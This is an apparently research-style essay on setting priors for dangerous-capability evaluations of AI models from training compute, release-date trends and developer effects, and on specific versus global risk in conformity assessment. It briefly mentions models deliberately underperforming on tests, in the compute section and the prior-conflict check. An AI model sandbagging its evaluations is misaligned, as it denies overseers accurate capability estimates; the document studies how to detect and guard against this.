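The trend also describes one kind of work, tasks with verifiable results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did much worse when the new tasks required judgement. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. A threshold for automating AI research covers both kinds of work, so a prior taken from the horizon trend would probably be centred too high. The assessor would need a separate trend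 for judgement tasks, but there are too few measurements so far to fit one.

A release date is only a stand-in for what goes into a model. The trend gives two models released on the same day the same prior, even if one used ten times as much training compute as the other.

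## Priors from training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The developer knows it before running any test, and the model can't change it by underperforming. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute has added about 8 points of capability. (Figures in this section are invented unless a source is named.) Two models released on the same day can then have different priors. If one has a prior mean of 90, a model trained with ten times the compute has a prior mean of 98. If both have u_0 = 4 and both score 96 with u_m = 4, their exceedance probabilities are 0.7% and 14.4%, so only the model with less compute passes the 5% rule.

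### From compute to loss to success

The traditional prediction has two steps, which Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, write out in nearly this form:

L = γ + α·C^(−β)

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^((L − L_0)/w))

The first step predicts the training loss L, which measures how badly the model predicts text, from compute C. The loss falls as a power of compute towards a floor γ. The second step uses an S-shaped curve to predict the success rate on a set of tasks from the loss. L_0 is the loss at which the model succeeds half the time, and w controls how steep the curve is.

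The first step has two sources of variance. One is uncertainty about the power law, especially the exponent β. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) illustrates how this error grows with the logarithm of the distance from the fitted runs. If β is uncertain by 0.01, the predicted loss above the floor is uncertain by about 2.3% for a tenfold extrapolation and 6.9% for a thousandfold one.

The other source of uncertainty is that a new model won't land exactly on the curve. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) warns that refitting the curve to resampled data, a common way to get error bars, misses this scatter. It recommends holding out some runs that lie in the direction of the extrapolation, predicting them, and using the prediction errors to set the interval.

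The second step adds the uncertainty in the midpoint. The success rate depends only on the difference L − L_0, so the two variances add. If the standard uncertainty is 0.03 for the predicted loss and 0.04 for the midpoint, it is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05 for the difference.

An error in the midpoint matters most when the model is close to the threshold. Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate and w is 0.05. If the true midpoint is 0.04 higher than the assessor thinks, the tasks are easier than expected. A model with a predicted success rate of 1% then actually succeeds 2.2% of the time, still far below the threshold, but one with a predicted rate of 40% succeeds 60% of the time and exceeds it.

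van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, ran into both problems when they tested the two-step method on Delphi, a series of open models trained in the same way with increasing amounts of compute. The small models scored near zero on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, so their results couldn't locate the midpoint. The method predicted almost no success at any size and missed the larger models' accuracy by 16 to 24 percentage points. Stronger models from other developers did locate the midpoint, but the largest Delphi model was near the steepest part of the curve, so small errors in predicted loss became large errors in accuracy. A developer training the strongest model so far wouldn't have stronger models to borrow from anyway.

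### How forecasts of task success have improved

Within limits, several newer methods forecast success on practical tasks from compute much better than earlier methods did. As recently as 2025, researchers often said, fairly given the methods they had, that such success was too unpredictable to forecast from compute, even though loss scaled smoothly.

One improvement is to predict accuracy directly from compute, without predicting loss first. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted the logarithm of accuracy to compute. When they predicted the accuracy of larger models, the mean relative error was 2.0%, compared with 6.4% for the two-step method with an S-curve. The two-step method often matched the data used for fitting better but extrapolated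 worse, because the second step amplified errors from the first. The largest held-out models used at most 6.7 times as much compute as the fitted ones, and the researchers left out small models that scored within 5 points of chance.

For dangerous capabilities, every earlier model may have scored close to zero, which gives little information for predicting a larger model's score. Van Adrichem and colleagues get more information from these weak models by making the test easier. For example, they show the model part of a worked solution and vary how much it sees. Accuracy rises smoothly with the size of the hint, much as it does with compute. They model accuracy as a single function of compute and hint size, then use it to predict how a larger model would score with no hint.

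On the Delphi models, a hinted law fitted to models trained with at most 10^20 operations predicted the accuracy of a model trained with 10^23, which was 25.9%, to within 3 points. A standard law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. If the errors were normal, the prior's standard uncertainty u_0 would be about 31 points without hints and 6.4 with them. A prior with the larger uncertainty is close to useless, but one with the smaller could affect a verdict.

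Forecasts from compute alone work over a shorter range. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) studied tasks that require a model to write out its answer. They used checkpoints of the Pythia models, which span about five orders of magnitude in compute, and 128 problems from each of two maths benchmarks. They repeatedly left out the models trained with the most compute and tried to predict the largest model's performance from the rest. On GSM8K, the forecasts were reliable only if the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. With 10,000 attempts at each problem, that factor fell to about 30. A large developer probably has earlier models within that range, but the study covers only one model family, and the shorter range applies to an attacker who can retry many times.

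Truong and colleagues replace loss with ability, as measured by item response theory. They find that ability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, which is convenient for a threshold because the line gives a prior mean on the same scale as the score. They used 6,612 checkpoints, trained on 25 different data mixtures, and estimated each new model's ability from only 50 questions per benchmark. They mainly tested whether results from small models could predict which mixture would give the better model at 1 billion parameters. Their method matched or beat the traditional one on seven of ten benchmarks. It failed on the other three, where nearly all the questions were equally hard.

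That test concerns which of two models is better, but a threshold decision depends on how capable a model is. A forecast can rank models correctly while placing all of them 5 points too low. The method also requires questions whose difficulty is known from earlier models' answers, and such questions may not exist for a new dangerous capability.

### Average performance and attainable performance

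Models trained with the same compute can differ a lot in capability, because developers use different data and refine their models differently after the main training run. Threshold decisions usually concern a strong developer's best model, so a curve through the average probably gives too low an estimate.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the performance attainable with a given amount of compute. It uses about 5,000 existing results and more than 2,000 new ones on six benchmarks to fit an S-curve that 98% of models should fall below. At 10^24 operations, for example, the attainable accuracy is 54% on a set of hard maths problems and 83% on a test of following instructions.

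To see the effect on a verdict, suppose models trained with a certain amount of compute average 86 on the running example's scale, and 98% of them are below 96. If their capabilities are normally distributed, 96 is 2.05 standard deviations above the average, so u_0 = 10/2.05 = 4.9. A new model scores 96 with u_m = 4.

| Prior mean | Posterior mean | Exceedance probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
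| 86 (average) | 92.0 | 0.5% | Pass |
| 96 (attainable) | 96.0 | 9.8% | Fail |

Centring the prior on the boundary means assuming that this developer is about as good as the best. That seems reasonable for a frontier developer, but it would be too pessimistic for a university group, where the average would be a better starting point.

Zhang and colleagues tested the boundary by fitting it to one period and checking it on models from the next. The share of models below it differed from 98% by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a boundary that ignored compute. On four of the six tasks, the error stayed within 2 points throughout. The maths boundary moved up over time, and the instruction-following boundary moved a little.

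These are decent results, but only 2% of models are supposed to be above the boundary, so an error of 2.2 points could double that share. The later periods were also only three months long, so "stable" means stable from one quarter to the next. On MMLU-Pro, one of the four stable tasks, the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 15% to 52% between the earliest and latest releases. This rise doesn't contradict the stable boundary, because newer models of that size probably used more training data and therefore more compute. On the maths problems, the attainable score for a model of that size rose from 3% to 94%.

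The boundary can also be too low. Zhang and colleagues fitted it mostly to models that anyone can download, and they point out that a group of models underrepresented in their data could do better with the same compute. Models that a company trains with unpublished methods might be such a group.

### Post-training and inference compute

Most compute-based forecasts count only pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model with post-training, such as reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Zhang and colleagues found that post-training changes scores little on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but a lot on maths and following instructions. If a dangerous capability depends more on reasoning than on recall, pretraining compute predicts it poorly. The law from Krajewski and colleagues covers only pretraining,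 and they warn that later training can change the results.

These forecasts also leave out inference compute, which is the compute a model uses while working on a task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured success at different limits on the number of tokens (pieces of text) a model could process. Newer models often started solving tasks at smaller limits and usually did better at the largest limit, and on cybersecurity challenges, the order of models by release date nearly matched their order by success. An assessor therefore has to state which token limit a prior applies to. A prior from older models that had 100,000 tokens per task may be far too low for a new model that has 10 million.

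The assessor could respond by widening the prior, but correcting its mean matters at least as much, because post-training and longer reasoning mostly raise capability. Suppose the pretraining forecast is 90 with u_0 = 4, and the new model scores 96 with u_m = 4. Raising u_0 to 6 increases the exceedance probability from 0.7% to about 4%, so the model still passes. If the assessor also raises the prior mean to 94 because they think post-training has added about 4 points, the probability is 8.3% and the model fails.

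### The European Union's presumption at 10^25 operations

The European Union's AI Act uses training compute in a similar way. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can reject that argument, and it can also designate a model that is below the threshold.

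This works like a rebuttable prior. Regulators form a view from compute before anyone has tested the model, and specific evidence can overturn that view. But the presumption sets the burden of proof without giving a probability that the model is dangerous, and the Act doesn't specify how much a given test score should count against the presumption.

The presumption also covers a model trained with 1.01 × 10^25 operations but not one trained with 0.99 × 10^25, although at 8 points per tenfold increase their prior means would differ by less than a tenth of a point. A fitted prior changes as new models arrive, whereas the legal figure stays the same until the Commission amends it, even if better training methods let developers get more capability from the same compute.

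### Combining predecessors, dates and compute

An assessor may now have three priors for the same model, based on its predecessor, the trend over time and training compute. These priors aren't independent because they draw on the same few models, so multiplying them would count some evidence more than once. The predecessor, for example, is also a point on both the trend line and the compute curve.

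Suppose each of the three priors has a mean of 90 and a standard uncertainty of u_0 = 4. Multiplying them leaves the mean at 90 but reduces the standard uncertainty to 4/√3 ≈ 2.3. The table shows the results when the model scores 102, which is above the threshold.

| Prior | u_0 | Posterior mean | Exceedance probability | Highest passing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the three | 4 | 96 | 7.9% | 100.7 |
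| All three multiplied | 2.3 | 93 | 0.02% | 116.8 |

If the three priors contain the same information, the second row is wrong because the assessor has counted one piece of evidence three times. The model could then pass with a score almost 17 points above the threshold.

In practice the overlap is partial but large. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) uses release date as a stand-in for both better algorithms and more compute. The part of the trend credited to better algorithms may also depend on compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that some innovations help more at larger scale, so much of the measured progress may have come from the growth in compute. Based on extrapolation, it attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two such innovations.

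*One Capability or Many?* (2026) offers more indirect evidence by measuring how far a single factor accounts for models' results across benchmarks. In 58 models with known compute, adjusting for release date reduced that factor's share of the common variance by 16.5 percentage points, while adjusting for both date and compute reduced it by only 9.3 points. The paper suggests this is probably because later models are also larger, so date and compute carry overlapping information.

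The remedy is to fit one regression to all the earlier models, so that each counts once:

capability = a + b·log C + c·date + developer effect + scatter

The developer effect measures whether a company's models tend to be better than their compute and date predict. A predecessor's score provides much of the same information. The fitted equation gives a prior mean for the new model and a u_0 that includes the uncertainty in the coefficients and the scatter around the fit.

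Researchers have already built most of what a compute-based prior needs. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) regresses benchmark scores on training compute, publication date and developer. It excludes reasoning models because the data don't include the compute those models use while reasoning. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) fit a statistical model to data on 285 language models from 170 families. In it, a language model's abilities depend on its family, its size and the amount of training data, and the method gives a prediction interval for an untested model. They treat a fine-tuned model as a separate family from its base model because the effect of fine-tuning is hard to predict.

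An assessor could measure capability on a scale like the one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which is built from 179 models' scores on 38 benchmarks. The scale doesn't depend on any assumption about how capability grows with time or compute, so using those two variables to predict capability isn't circular.

A joint regression also gives a wider prior for unusual models. Suppose there are 20 earlier models with a scatter of 4 points, the correlation between date and log compute is 0.9, and the developer effect is left out for simplicity. For a new model that is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both variables, u_0 is 4.3. For a model released on the same day with log compute 3 standard deviations above average, u_0 is 5.5. It is larger because date and compute usually rose together in the earlier models, so the regression can't precisely estimate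 how much the extra compute should add.

If outsiders have to estimate a model's compute, the uncertainty in their estimate widens the prior further. The regression also can't remove measurement error that the earlier scores share with the new one, so the assessor has to allow for that error separately.

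## The risk for one model and the risk across many models

A regulator might want to publish a single pass mark for all developers' models before anyone runs the test. The exceedance probability can't show how well that mark would work, because calculating it requires a model's score. The regulator needs to know how often, across all the models that might take the test, a model above the threshold would pass.

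Metrologists distinguish specific risk from global risk. Specific risk is the probability that the decision about a particular item is wrong, given its measured value. Global risk is the probability that inspection will lead to a wrong decision about an item drawn at random from a population. For the same test and pass mark, the two can differ by a factor of more than thirty. The figures for AI models in this section are invented.

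### Specific risk

An inspection has four possible outcomes, which OIML's edition of JCGM 106 calls valid acceptance, false acceptance, valid rejection and false rejection. Once the score m is known, only one kind of mistake remains possible. If the model passes, the mistake would be a false acceptance, and the specific consumer's risk is

R*_C = 1 − P(Y ≤ T | m)

This is the exceedance probability under another name. If the model fails, the mistake would be a false rejection, and the specific producer's risk is the conformity probability:

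R*_P = P(Y ≤ T | m)

Suppose a group of frontier models has a prior mean of 98 with u_0 = 4. The test has u_m = 4, and a model passes if it scores below the threshold of 100. A model that scores 99 passes. Its posterior is centred on 98.5 with a standard uncertainty of 2.83, so its specific consumer's risk is 29.8%. A model that scores 101 fails even though it has a 57% chance of being below the threshold, which is its specific producer's risk.

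### Global risk

Before the test, both the capability and the score are unknown, so the calculation has to cover every combination of the two. The probability density of a combination is the prior density of the capability multiplied by the density of the score given that capability. For a threshold T and a pass mark A, the global consumer's and producer's risks are

R_C = ∫∫ g_0(η) · h(m | η) dm dη, with η above T and m at or below A

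R_P = ∫∫ g_0(η) · h(m | η) dm dη, with η at or below T and m above A

Here g_0 describes a population, such as the output of a machine. If the measurement error is normal, the inner integral equals Φ((A − η)/u_m), the probability that a model with true capability η passes. With the pass mark at 100, a model at 102 passes 31% of the time and one at 106 passes 7%. R_C adds up these probabilities for all capabilities above the threshold, weighted by how common each is.

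Göb and colleagues also write the global consumer's risk as a sum over passing scores, with the specific risk at each score multiplied by the probability of that score. A few very risky passes can therefore have little effect on the total if most passes are safe.

### The resistor example

JCGM 106 gives the example of a supplier of precision resistors. Each resistor should have a resistance of 1,500 ohms and conforms if it is within 0.2 ohms of that. The supplier measured a sample of its machine's output with a very accurate meter and found that the resistances followed a bell curve centred on 1,500 ohms with a standard deviation of 0.12 ohms. About 10% of the resistors are therefore out of tolerance.

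A more precise machine would cost too much, so the supplier inspects every resistor using a fast meter with a standard uncertainty of 0.04 ohms. To protect customers, the supplier also adds a guard band by accepting only readings within 0.18 ohms of 1,500 ohms. The formulas then give a global consumer's risk of 1% and a global producer's risk of 7%.

In an average batch of 100 resistors, 90 are good and 10 are bad. The inspection accepts 83 good ones and 1 bad one, and rejects 7 good ones and 9 bad ones. This reduces the share of bad resistors from 10% in the batch to about 1% among those shipped. But 7 of the 16 rejected resistors, or 44%, are good, which the guide describes as a necessary tradeoff for protecting customers.

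The 1% is an average over resistors with very different specific risks. A resistor that reads 1,500.18 ohms, the highest acceptable value, has a specific consumer's risk of about 16%, while one that reads 1,500 ohms has almost none. Someone who buys thousands of resistors can use the average, but someone who buys only the one that read 1,500.18 ohms should use the 16%.

### Three percentages for the same mistake

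The supplier wrongly accepts one resistor per batch. That is 1% of the 100 resistors made, 1.2% of the 84 accepted, and 10% of the 10 bad ones. People often confuse these percentages, partly because published definitions of global risk are ambiguous.

The formula in JCGM 106 gives the first percentage, but the document's definition in words, the "probability that a non-conforming item will be accepted", sounds more like the third. ILAC, the global association of bodies that accredit laboratories, defines global risk in its *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019) as the "average probability that an accepted item is non-conforming", which sounds like the second.

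JCGM 106 makes a similar mistake in its ball bearing example. The manufacturer's pass mark gives a global producer's risk of 7.5%, which means that 7.5% of all bearings made are good but fail inspection. The guide concludes instead that about 75 of every 1,000 bearings that fail are good. Another 4.2% of all bearings are bad, and nearly all of those fail, so 11.6% fail in total. About 650 of every 1,000 failed bearings are good.

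The difference between 1% and 1.2% hardly matters for a resistor supplier, but it matters much more for AI models, because more of them may be above the threshold and the tests are less precise.

### The rule "pass if the score is below 100"

The table shows what happens on average to 1,000 of the frontier models described earlier, with a mean of 98 and u_0 = u_m = 4.

| True capability | Pass | Fail | Total |
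|---|---|---|---|
| At or below 100 | 549 | 142 | 691 |
| Above 100 | 89 | 220 | 309 |
| Total | 638 | 362 | 1,000 |

The global consumer's risk is 8.9% and the global producer's risk is 14.2%. Of the models that pass, 13.9% are above the threshold. Of the models above the threshold, 28.8% pass.

We can check the double integrals with an identity from Göb and colleagues. The global consumer's risk equals the share of models that pass, minus the share below the threshold, plus the global producer's risk. Here, 63.8 − 69.1 + 14.2 = 8.9, which matches the consumer's risk from the integral.

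If the test had four times as many tasks and u_m fell to 2, the global consumer's risk would fall to 5.7% and the global producer's risk to 7.6%.

Because the risks depend on the test's precision, accreditors don't treat simple acceptance as a complete rule. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), guidance from the United Kingdom's national accreditation body, UKAS, requires the rule to include a condition on measurement uncertainty, such as a maximum. UKAS argues that a customer can't sensibly agree to the risk of ignoring uncertainty, since nobody can say what that risk is.

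### Adding weak models to the population

Suppose the regulator's rule also covers small models with an average capability of 70, and there are nine of them for every frontier model. They almost never exceed the threshold or fail the test.

| Quantity | Frontier models only | With nine weak models for each |
|---|---|---|
| Global consumer's risk | 8.9% | 0.9% |
| Share of passed models that are above the threshold | 13.9% | 0.9% |
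| Share of models above the threshold that pass | 28.8% | 28.8% |
| Specific risk of a frontier model that scored 99 | 29.8% | 29.8% |

The global consumer's risk has fallen by a factor of ten only because the weak models increase the number that the regulator divides by. The test treats every frontier model exactly as before, and just as many dangerous ones pass.

A limit on global risk can therefore be meaningless. In the mixed population, only 3.1% of models are above the threshold, so a regulator who required a global consumer's risk of at most 5% could meet that limit by passing every model without testing any.

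Dilution can happen without bad faith. If the European Commission lowered the AI Act's figure of 10^25 operations and applied one test to every model covered, more weak models would enter the population and the global risk would probably fall. Screening has the opposite effect. OpenAI tests only deployments that might plausibly reach a threshold, which removes most of the easy cases and makes the global risk of its testing look higher.

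The third row of the table is more useful to a regulator because dilution doesn't affect it. But estimating it still requires knowing how far above the threshold the dangerous models tend to be. If most are at 101, many will pass, while if most are at 110, very few will.

Weak models in the population can dilute a frontier model's specific risk if the assessor handles the prior badly. A prior with separate peaks at 70 and 98 still gives a specific risk of 29.8% for a score of 99, because a weak model would almost never score that high. If the assessor instead summarises the whole population with a single bell curve, with a mean of 72.8 and a standard deviation of 9.3, the specific risk for the same score falls to 8.3%. The weak models then make the frontier model look safer, even though they provide no evidence about it.

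### Which population a frontier model belongs to

A model can belong to several populations, and each gives a different prior. The table shows how the choice of population affects the specific risk of a model that scored 99.

| Population used for the prior | Mean | u_0 | Specific risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's frontier models | 90 | 4 | 2.6% |
| All models covered, as one bell curve | 72.8 | 9.3 | 8.3% |
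| This year's frontier models | 98 | 4 | 29.8% |
| None, using the score alone | – | – | 40.1% |
| This year's frontier models from the same developer | 102 | 4 | 57.0% |

A manufacturer rarely has this problem, because its population is the items its machine makes. JCGM 106 describes global risk as suited to "nominally identical" items, which frontier models are not.

A sensible principle is to use everything known about the model that helps predict its capability. This principle rules out last year's models and the mixed population in the example, because the assessor knows that the model is new and at the frontier. It favours the last row if the developer's models do tend to be better than others. But narrower populations have fewer members. A developer may have released only two comparable models, too few to show whether their average of 102 was luck.

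The regression on compute, release date and developer from the previous section is a reasonable compromise. It estimates the effect of each feature from all the models, so the assessor doesn't need a group of earlier models that match the new one exactly. The population is then the hypothetical set of models that might have resulted from the same inputs.

JCGM 106 permits this, because it calculates global risk from probability distributions, partly so that inspectors do not need a large set of measured items that "may not, in fact, exist". For a single model, global risk is the probability, before the test, that the test will wrongly pass it. This helps with planning, because an assessor who finds the risk too high can add tasks before running the test. Once the model has a score, the specific risk replaces the global risk.

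### A small and changing population

The guide also states that the calculated risks will always agree, on average, with the measured frequencies of mistakes, but this is true only if the prior describes the population correctly. A resistor supplier can check the agreement by remeasuring some accepted resistors with a much better meter. The same check isn't possible for a frontier model's dangerous capabilities, because nobody has a much better test than those already in use.

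Even if a regulator later learned each model's true capability, there would be too few models to learn much about the global consumer's risk. If 20 models took the test and none was a false pass, the regulator could conclude with 95% confidence only that this risk was below about 14%.

Estimating the prior from a few scores isn't much better. Scores in the frontier population have a standard deviation of 5.7, so the average of five scores is uncertain by about 2.5 points. The global consumer's risk is about 4% if the true mean is 95.5 instead of 98, and about 13% if it is 100.5. The specific risk for a score of 99 is just as sensitive, ranging from 17% to 46%, so switching to specific risk doesn't solve the problem. An assessor can calculate specific risk without the prior, but this ignores useful evidence. Global risk can't be calculated without the prior, because the population is part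 of its definition.

The table shows what happens under the rule "pass if the score is below 100" as frontier models improve and the test stays the same.

| Mean capability of frontier models | Global consumer's risk | Share of passed models that are above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 94 | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| 98 | 8.9% | 13.9% |
| 102 | 14.2% | 39% |
| 106 | 10.1% | 70% |
| 110 | 3.5% | 90% |

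If each generation of models adds about 4 points, two generations raise the global consumer's risk from 0.2% to 8.9%. A regulator who checked the rule when the mean was 90 would have judged it very safe, and that judgment would soon be badly wrong.

In the last rows, where the mean is well above the threshold, the global consumer's risk falls again because hardly any models pass. At a mean of 110, it is only 3.5%, but 90% of the models that pass are above the threshold. A low global consumer's risk can therefore mean that the test works well, that nearly all the models are harmless, or that nearly all of them fail. The regulator has to look at the global producer's risk and the pass rate to tell these apart.

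### Choosing a pass mark

Suppose a regulator wants to limit the consumer's risk to 5% when testing models from the population with a mean of 98. The pass mark depends heavily on whether the limit applies to the risk for one model or the risk across many models.

| Rule | Pass mark | Models that pass | Global consumer's risk | Global producer's risk | Highest specific consumer's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
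| Score below the threshold | 100 | 64% | 8.9% | 14.2% | 36% |
| Global consumer's risk at most 5% | 98.1 | 51% | 5.0% | 23% | 25% |
| Specific consumer's risk at most 5% | 92.7 | 17% | 0.4% | 52% | 5% |

Global risk is useful to a regulator writing one rule for many models, because the regulator has to choose the pass mark before seeing any scores. Multiplying global risk by the number of models gives the expected number of dangerous models that will pass and of safe models that will fail. It also shows how many safe models a cautious rule fails. The specific limit in the last row fails about three quarters of the models that are actually below the threshold, which a regulator who looked only at individual decisions might never notice.

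The average risk is much less relevant when the decision is about one model whose failure could be severe, because correctly passing many harmless models does not help anyone harmed by a dangerous one. Using the average also discards the model's score. Under the first rule, the global consumer's risk is 8.9% for every model in the population, but the specific risk is 0.1% for a model that scored 85 and 30% for one that scored 99. Even a regulator who cared only about averages would be wrong to treat those two models alike.

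Much of the conflict disappears if the regulator weighs the costs of mistakes instead of setting a limit on one of the global risks. Let K_C be the cost of wrongly passing a model and K_P the cost of wrongly failing one. Raising the pass mark slightly lets through a few more models, all with scores right at the mark. If their specific consumer's risk is q, each extra pass adds an average cost of K_C · q and saves K_P · (1 − q). The total cost is lowest when these are equal:

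q = K_P / (K_C + K_P)

The pass mark that minimises the expected loss across the whole population therefore puts the same limit on each model's specific risk. A 5% limit is right if wrongly passing a model is 19 times as bad as wrongly failing one. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the limit should be about 0.1%. Adding weak models to the population barely changes the best pass mark, because almost none of them score near it.

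So a limit on specific risk seems the better default for frontier models, even when a regulator applies it to many of them. The regulator can still publish a pass mark in advance by calculating which score would reach the limit, if the models share a prior and the test's uncertainty is fixed. If each model has its own prior, the pass mark will differ between models, and developers may consider that unfair. Global risk is still useful for checking how many safe models would fail and whether a better test would be worth the money.

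### How calibration laboratories divide

Laboratories that check measuring instruments face the same choice. ILAC explains that some practitioners think a laboratory can report only specific risk if an instrument arrives with no history and the laboratory knows nothing about similar ones. UKAS's formulas follow this approach and calculate the risk from the single measurement, without using a population.

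Other customers have many instruments. They keep calibration records for each type and adjust how often they send instruments in, so that a target share passes each time. Instruments from such a system are rarely near the limit, and ILAC accepts that the customer can ask for a rule based on global risk. But it warns that an instrument that passes a rule with a 2% global risk may have a specific risk close to 50%.

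*From Confusion to Clarity* (Zumbrun, Jester and Cenker, 2025) recommends two rules from the handbook to an American calibration standard. They suggest Method 5, which limits specific risk, for work where one false acceptance could have serious consequences, as in aerospace or medical devices. They suggest Method 6, which limits global risk to 2%, for high-volume work where speed and consistency matter more.

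The rules can disagree about the same instrument. Suppose an instrument's error must be within 1 unit of zero and the standard uncertainty is 0.125. Method 5 with a 2.5% risk limit accepts measured errors up to 0.755, while Method 6 accepts errors up to 0.987. An instrument with a measured error of 0.98 therefore fails Method 5 but passes Method 6, even though its specific risk from the reading alone is about 44%. Zumbrun and colleagues insist that the customer choose the method before the measurement, because a customer who can choose afterwards will ask for whichever method passes the instrument.

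By their criteria, a frontier model belongs with the aircraft parts. A regulator also couldn't copy Method 6 directly, because its formula works only for symmetrical two-sided limits, and a capability threshold is one-sided. But the regulator could still use the idea behind the formula, which is to set the guard band for the worst case so that the laboratory doesn't need to know exactly how reliable the population is. In the AI example, if u_0 is 4, the global consumer's risk of the simple rule is at most about 14%, whatever the population's mean. A regulator that can't track a changing population could plan for that figure, although it would still need a believable value for u_0.

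### Lots, processes and several thresholds

Göb and colleagues' pass/fail version of JCGM 106 also applies to a lot (a batch of items that inspectors judge from a small sample), with the same definitions of specific and global risk.

Göb and colleagues used this version to examine ISO 2859-1, a widely used international sampling standard. For lots of 1,200 items with a limit of 10% bad, the standard's usual plan samples 80 items and accepts the lot if at most 14 are bad. A lot can therefore pass with 17.5% of its sample bad, well over the limit. They found that the specific consumer's risk is close to 100% for a lot that only just passes such a plan.

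The plan is less absurd than it looks, because the standard is for a continuing series of lots from one process, and its plans rarely reject lots from a process at the limit. But the buyer has to decide about the lot that has just arrived. Göb and colleagues want such standards to also report the JCGM risks, so that the buyer can see this.

Uhlig, Colson and colleagues (2022) give an extreme case in *Application of the Bayesian conformity assessment framework from JCGM 106:2012 for lot inspection*. Inspectors who check imported animal products for drug residues may get only one item per lot. In the paper's example, an item is bad if it contains more than 2.5 milligrams of residue per kilogram, and a lot conforms if at most 1% of its items are bad. The prior assumes that an average of 11% of the animals received the drug. If the tested item has no residue, the lot passes with a specific consumer's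 risk of 16.7%. If the item measures exactly 2.5 milligrams per kilogram, the lot still passes under the example's lenient rule, but the specific risk is 91.4%. Uhlig and colleagues caution that the global risks depend mainly on the prior and may not be informative, which is especially true when the sample is this small.

The closest equivalent in AI to a lot might be a set of fine-tuned versions of one model. Suppose customers have made 20 versions, and an assessor tests 5 and finds them all clearly below the threshold. If the prior for the share of versions above the threshold is Beta(1,19), the posterior is Beta(1,24), and each untested version has a 4% chance of being above. The probability that all 15 untested versions are below is 24/(24 + 15), or 62%. So there is a 38% chance that at least one is above the threshold, although each version would pass the 5% rule on its own.

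Testing one model against several thresholds creates a similar problem. The *IUPAC/CITAC Guide* (2020) extends JCGM 106 to materials with several regulated components, such as medicines and alloys. If each of three independent components passes with a specific consumer's risk of 5%, there is a 14% probability that at least one is over its limit. With four components, the probability is 19%.

OpenAI's framework covers three kinds of capability. If the three risks were independent, a model that only just passed a 5% rule for each would have a 14% chance of exceeding at least one threshold, and keeping the total at 5% would require a limit of about 1.7% for each. The true chance is probably lower than 14%, because a model that is unexpectedly good at one kind of task is often good at others, so the risks overlap.

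## Detecting a conflict between the prior and the test result

Every risk in the previous section depends on a prior, and the formulas give a probability even when the prior is bad. With a prior mean of 90 and u_0 = 1, a model that scores 108 still passes, with an exceedance probability of less than one in a billion billion, which nobody should believe. Bayesian statisticians detect such cases by comparing the score with the scores expected under the prior. The scores and priors from here to the account of Claude Mythos Preview are invented.

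### Which scores to expect

A score is the true capability plus a measurement error, m = Y + e. Before the test, the assessor's distribution for Y has mean y_0 and variance u_0², and the error has mean zero and variance u_m². If the two are independent, their variances add, so the score should follow a normal curve with mean y_0 and standard deviation

√(u_0² + u_m²)

Statisticians call this the prior predictive distribution. For other shapes of prior or error, the density of a score m is

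∫ g_0(η) · h(m | η) dη

The constant C in Bayes' theorem is one divided by this integral, so an assessor who has calculated a posterior has already done much of the calculation needed to detect a conflict.

The check is the probability of a score at least as far from the prior mean as the observed one:

p = 2[1 − Φ(|m − y_0| / √(u_0² + u_m²))]

In the running example, the standard deviation is √32 = 5.66, and 95% of scores should fall between 78.9 and 101.1.

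| Score | Standard deviations from 90 | Tail probability | Exceedance probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 1.1 | 29% | 0.7% | Pass |
| 108 | 3.2 | 0.15% | 36% | Fail |
| 72 | −3.2 | 0.15% | Under one in a billion | Pass |

The model that scores 108 still fails, but its 36% exceedance probability is hard to trust. Its posterior is centred on 99, below the threshold, and is exactly as narrow as it would be if the score had been 90. Without the prior, the exceedance probability would be 97.7%.

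The score of 72 is more worrying in practice, because the model passes easily even though a broken scaffold or deliberate underperformance could explain a score that low. An assessor who checked only for surprisingly high scores would miss the conflict.

With these uncertainties, the highest passing score is 100.7, so a model with a surprisingly high score never passes. For high scores, the check matters most when the prior is overconfident. With u_0 = 1, a model that scores 108 still passes, but its score has a tail probability of about 1 in 80,000. The check also helps with the earlier mistake of multiplying three overlapping priors, which let a model pass with a score of 102. Under that prior, a score that far from 90 has a tail probability of 0.9%.

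### Separating a bad prior from a bad measurement model

In 1980, the statistician George Box proposed comparing data with the prior predictive distribution. If the data have a low probability under that distribution, something is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show whether the fault is in the prior or the measurement model. *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict* (Evans and Moshonov, 2006) distinguishes a wrong measurement model, under which the data would be surprising whatever the true value, from a bad prior, which puts nearly all its weight on the wrong values. It uses "prior-data conflict" only for the bad prior. More data will eventually overwhelm a bad prior but can't repair a wrong measurement model, so Evans and Moshonov check the measurement model first and check the prior only if the model passes.

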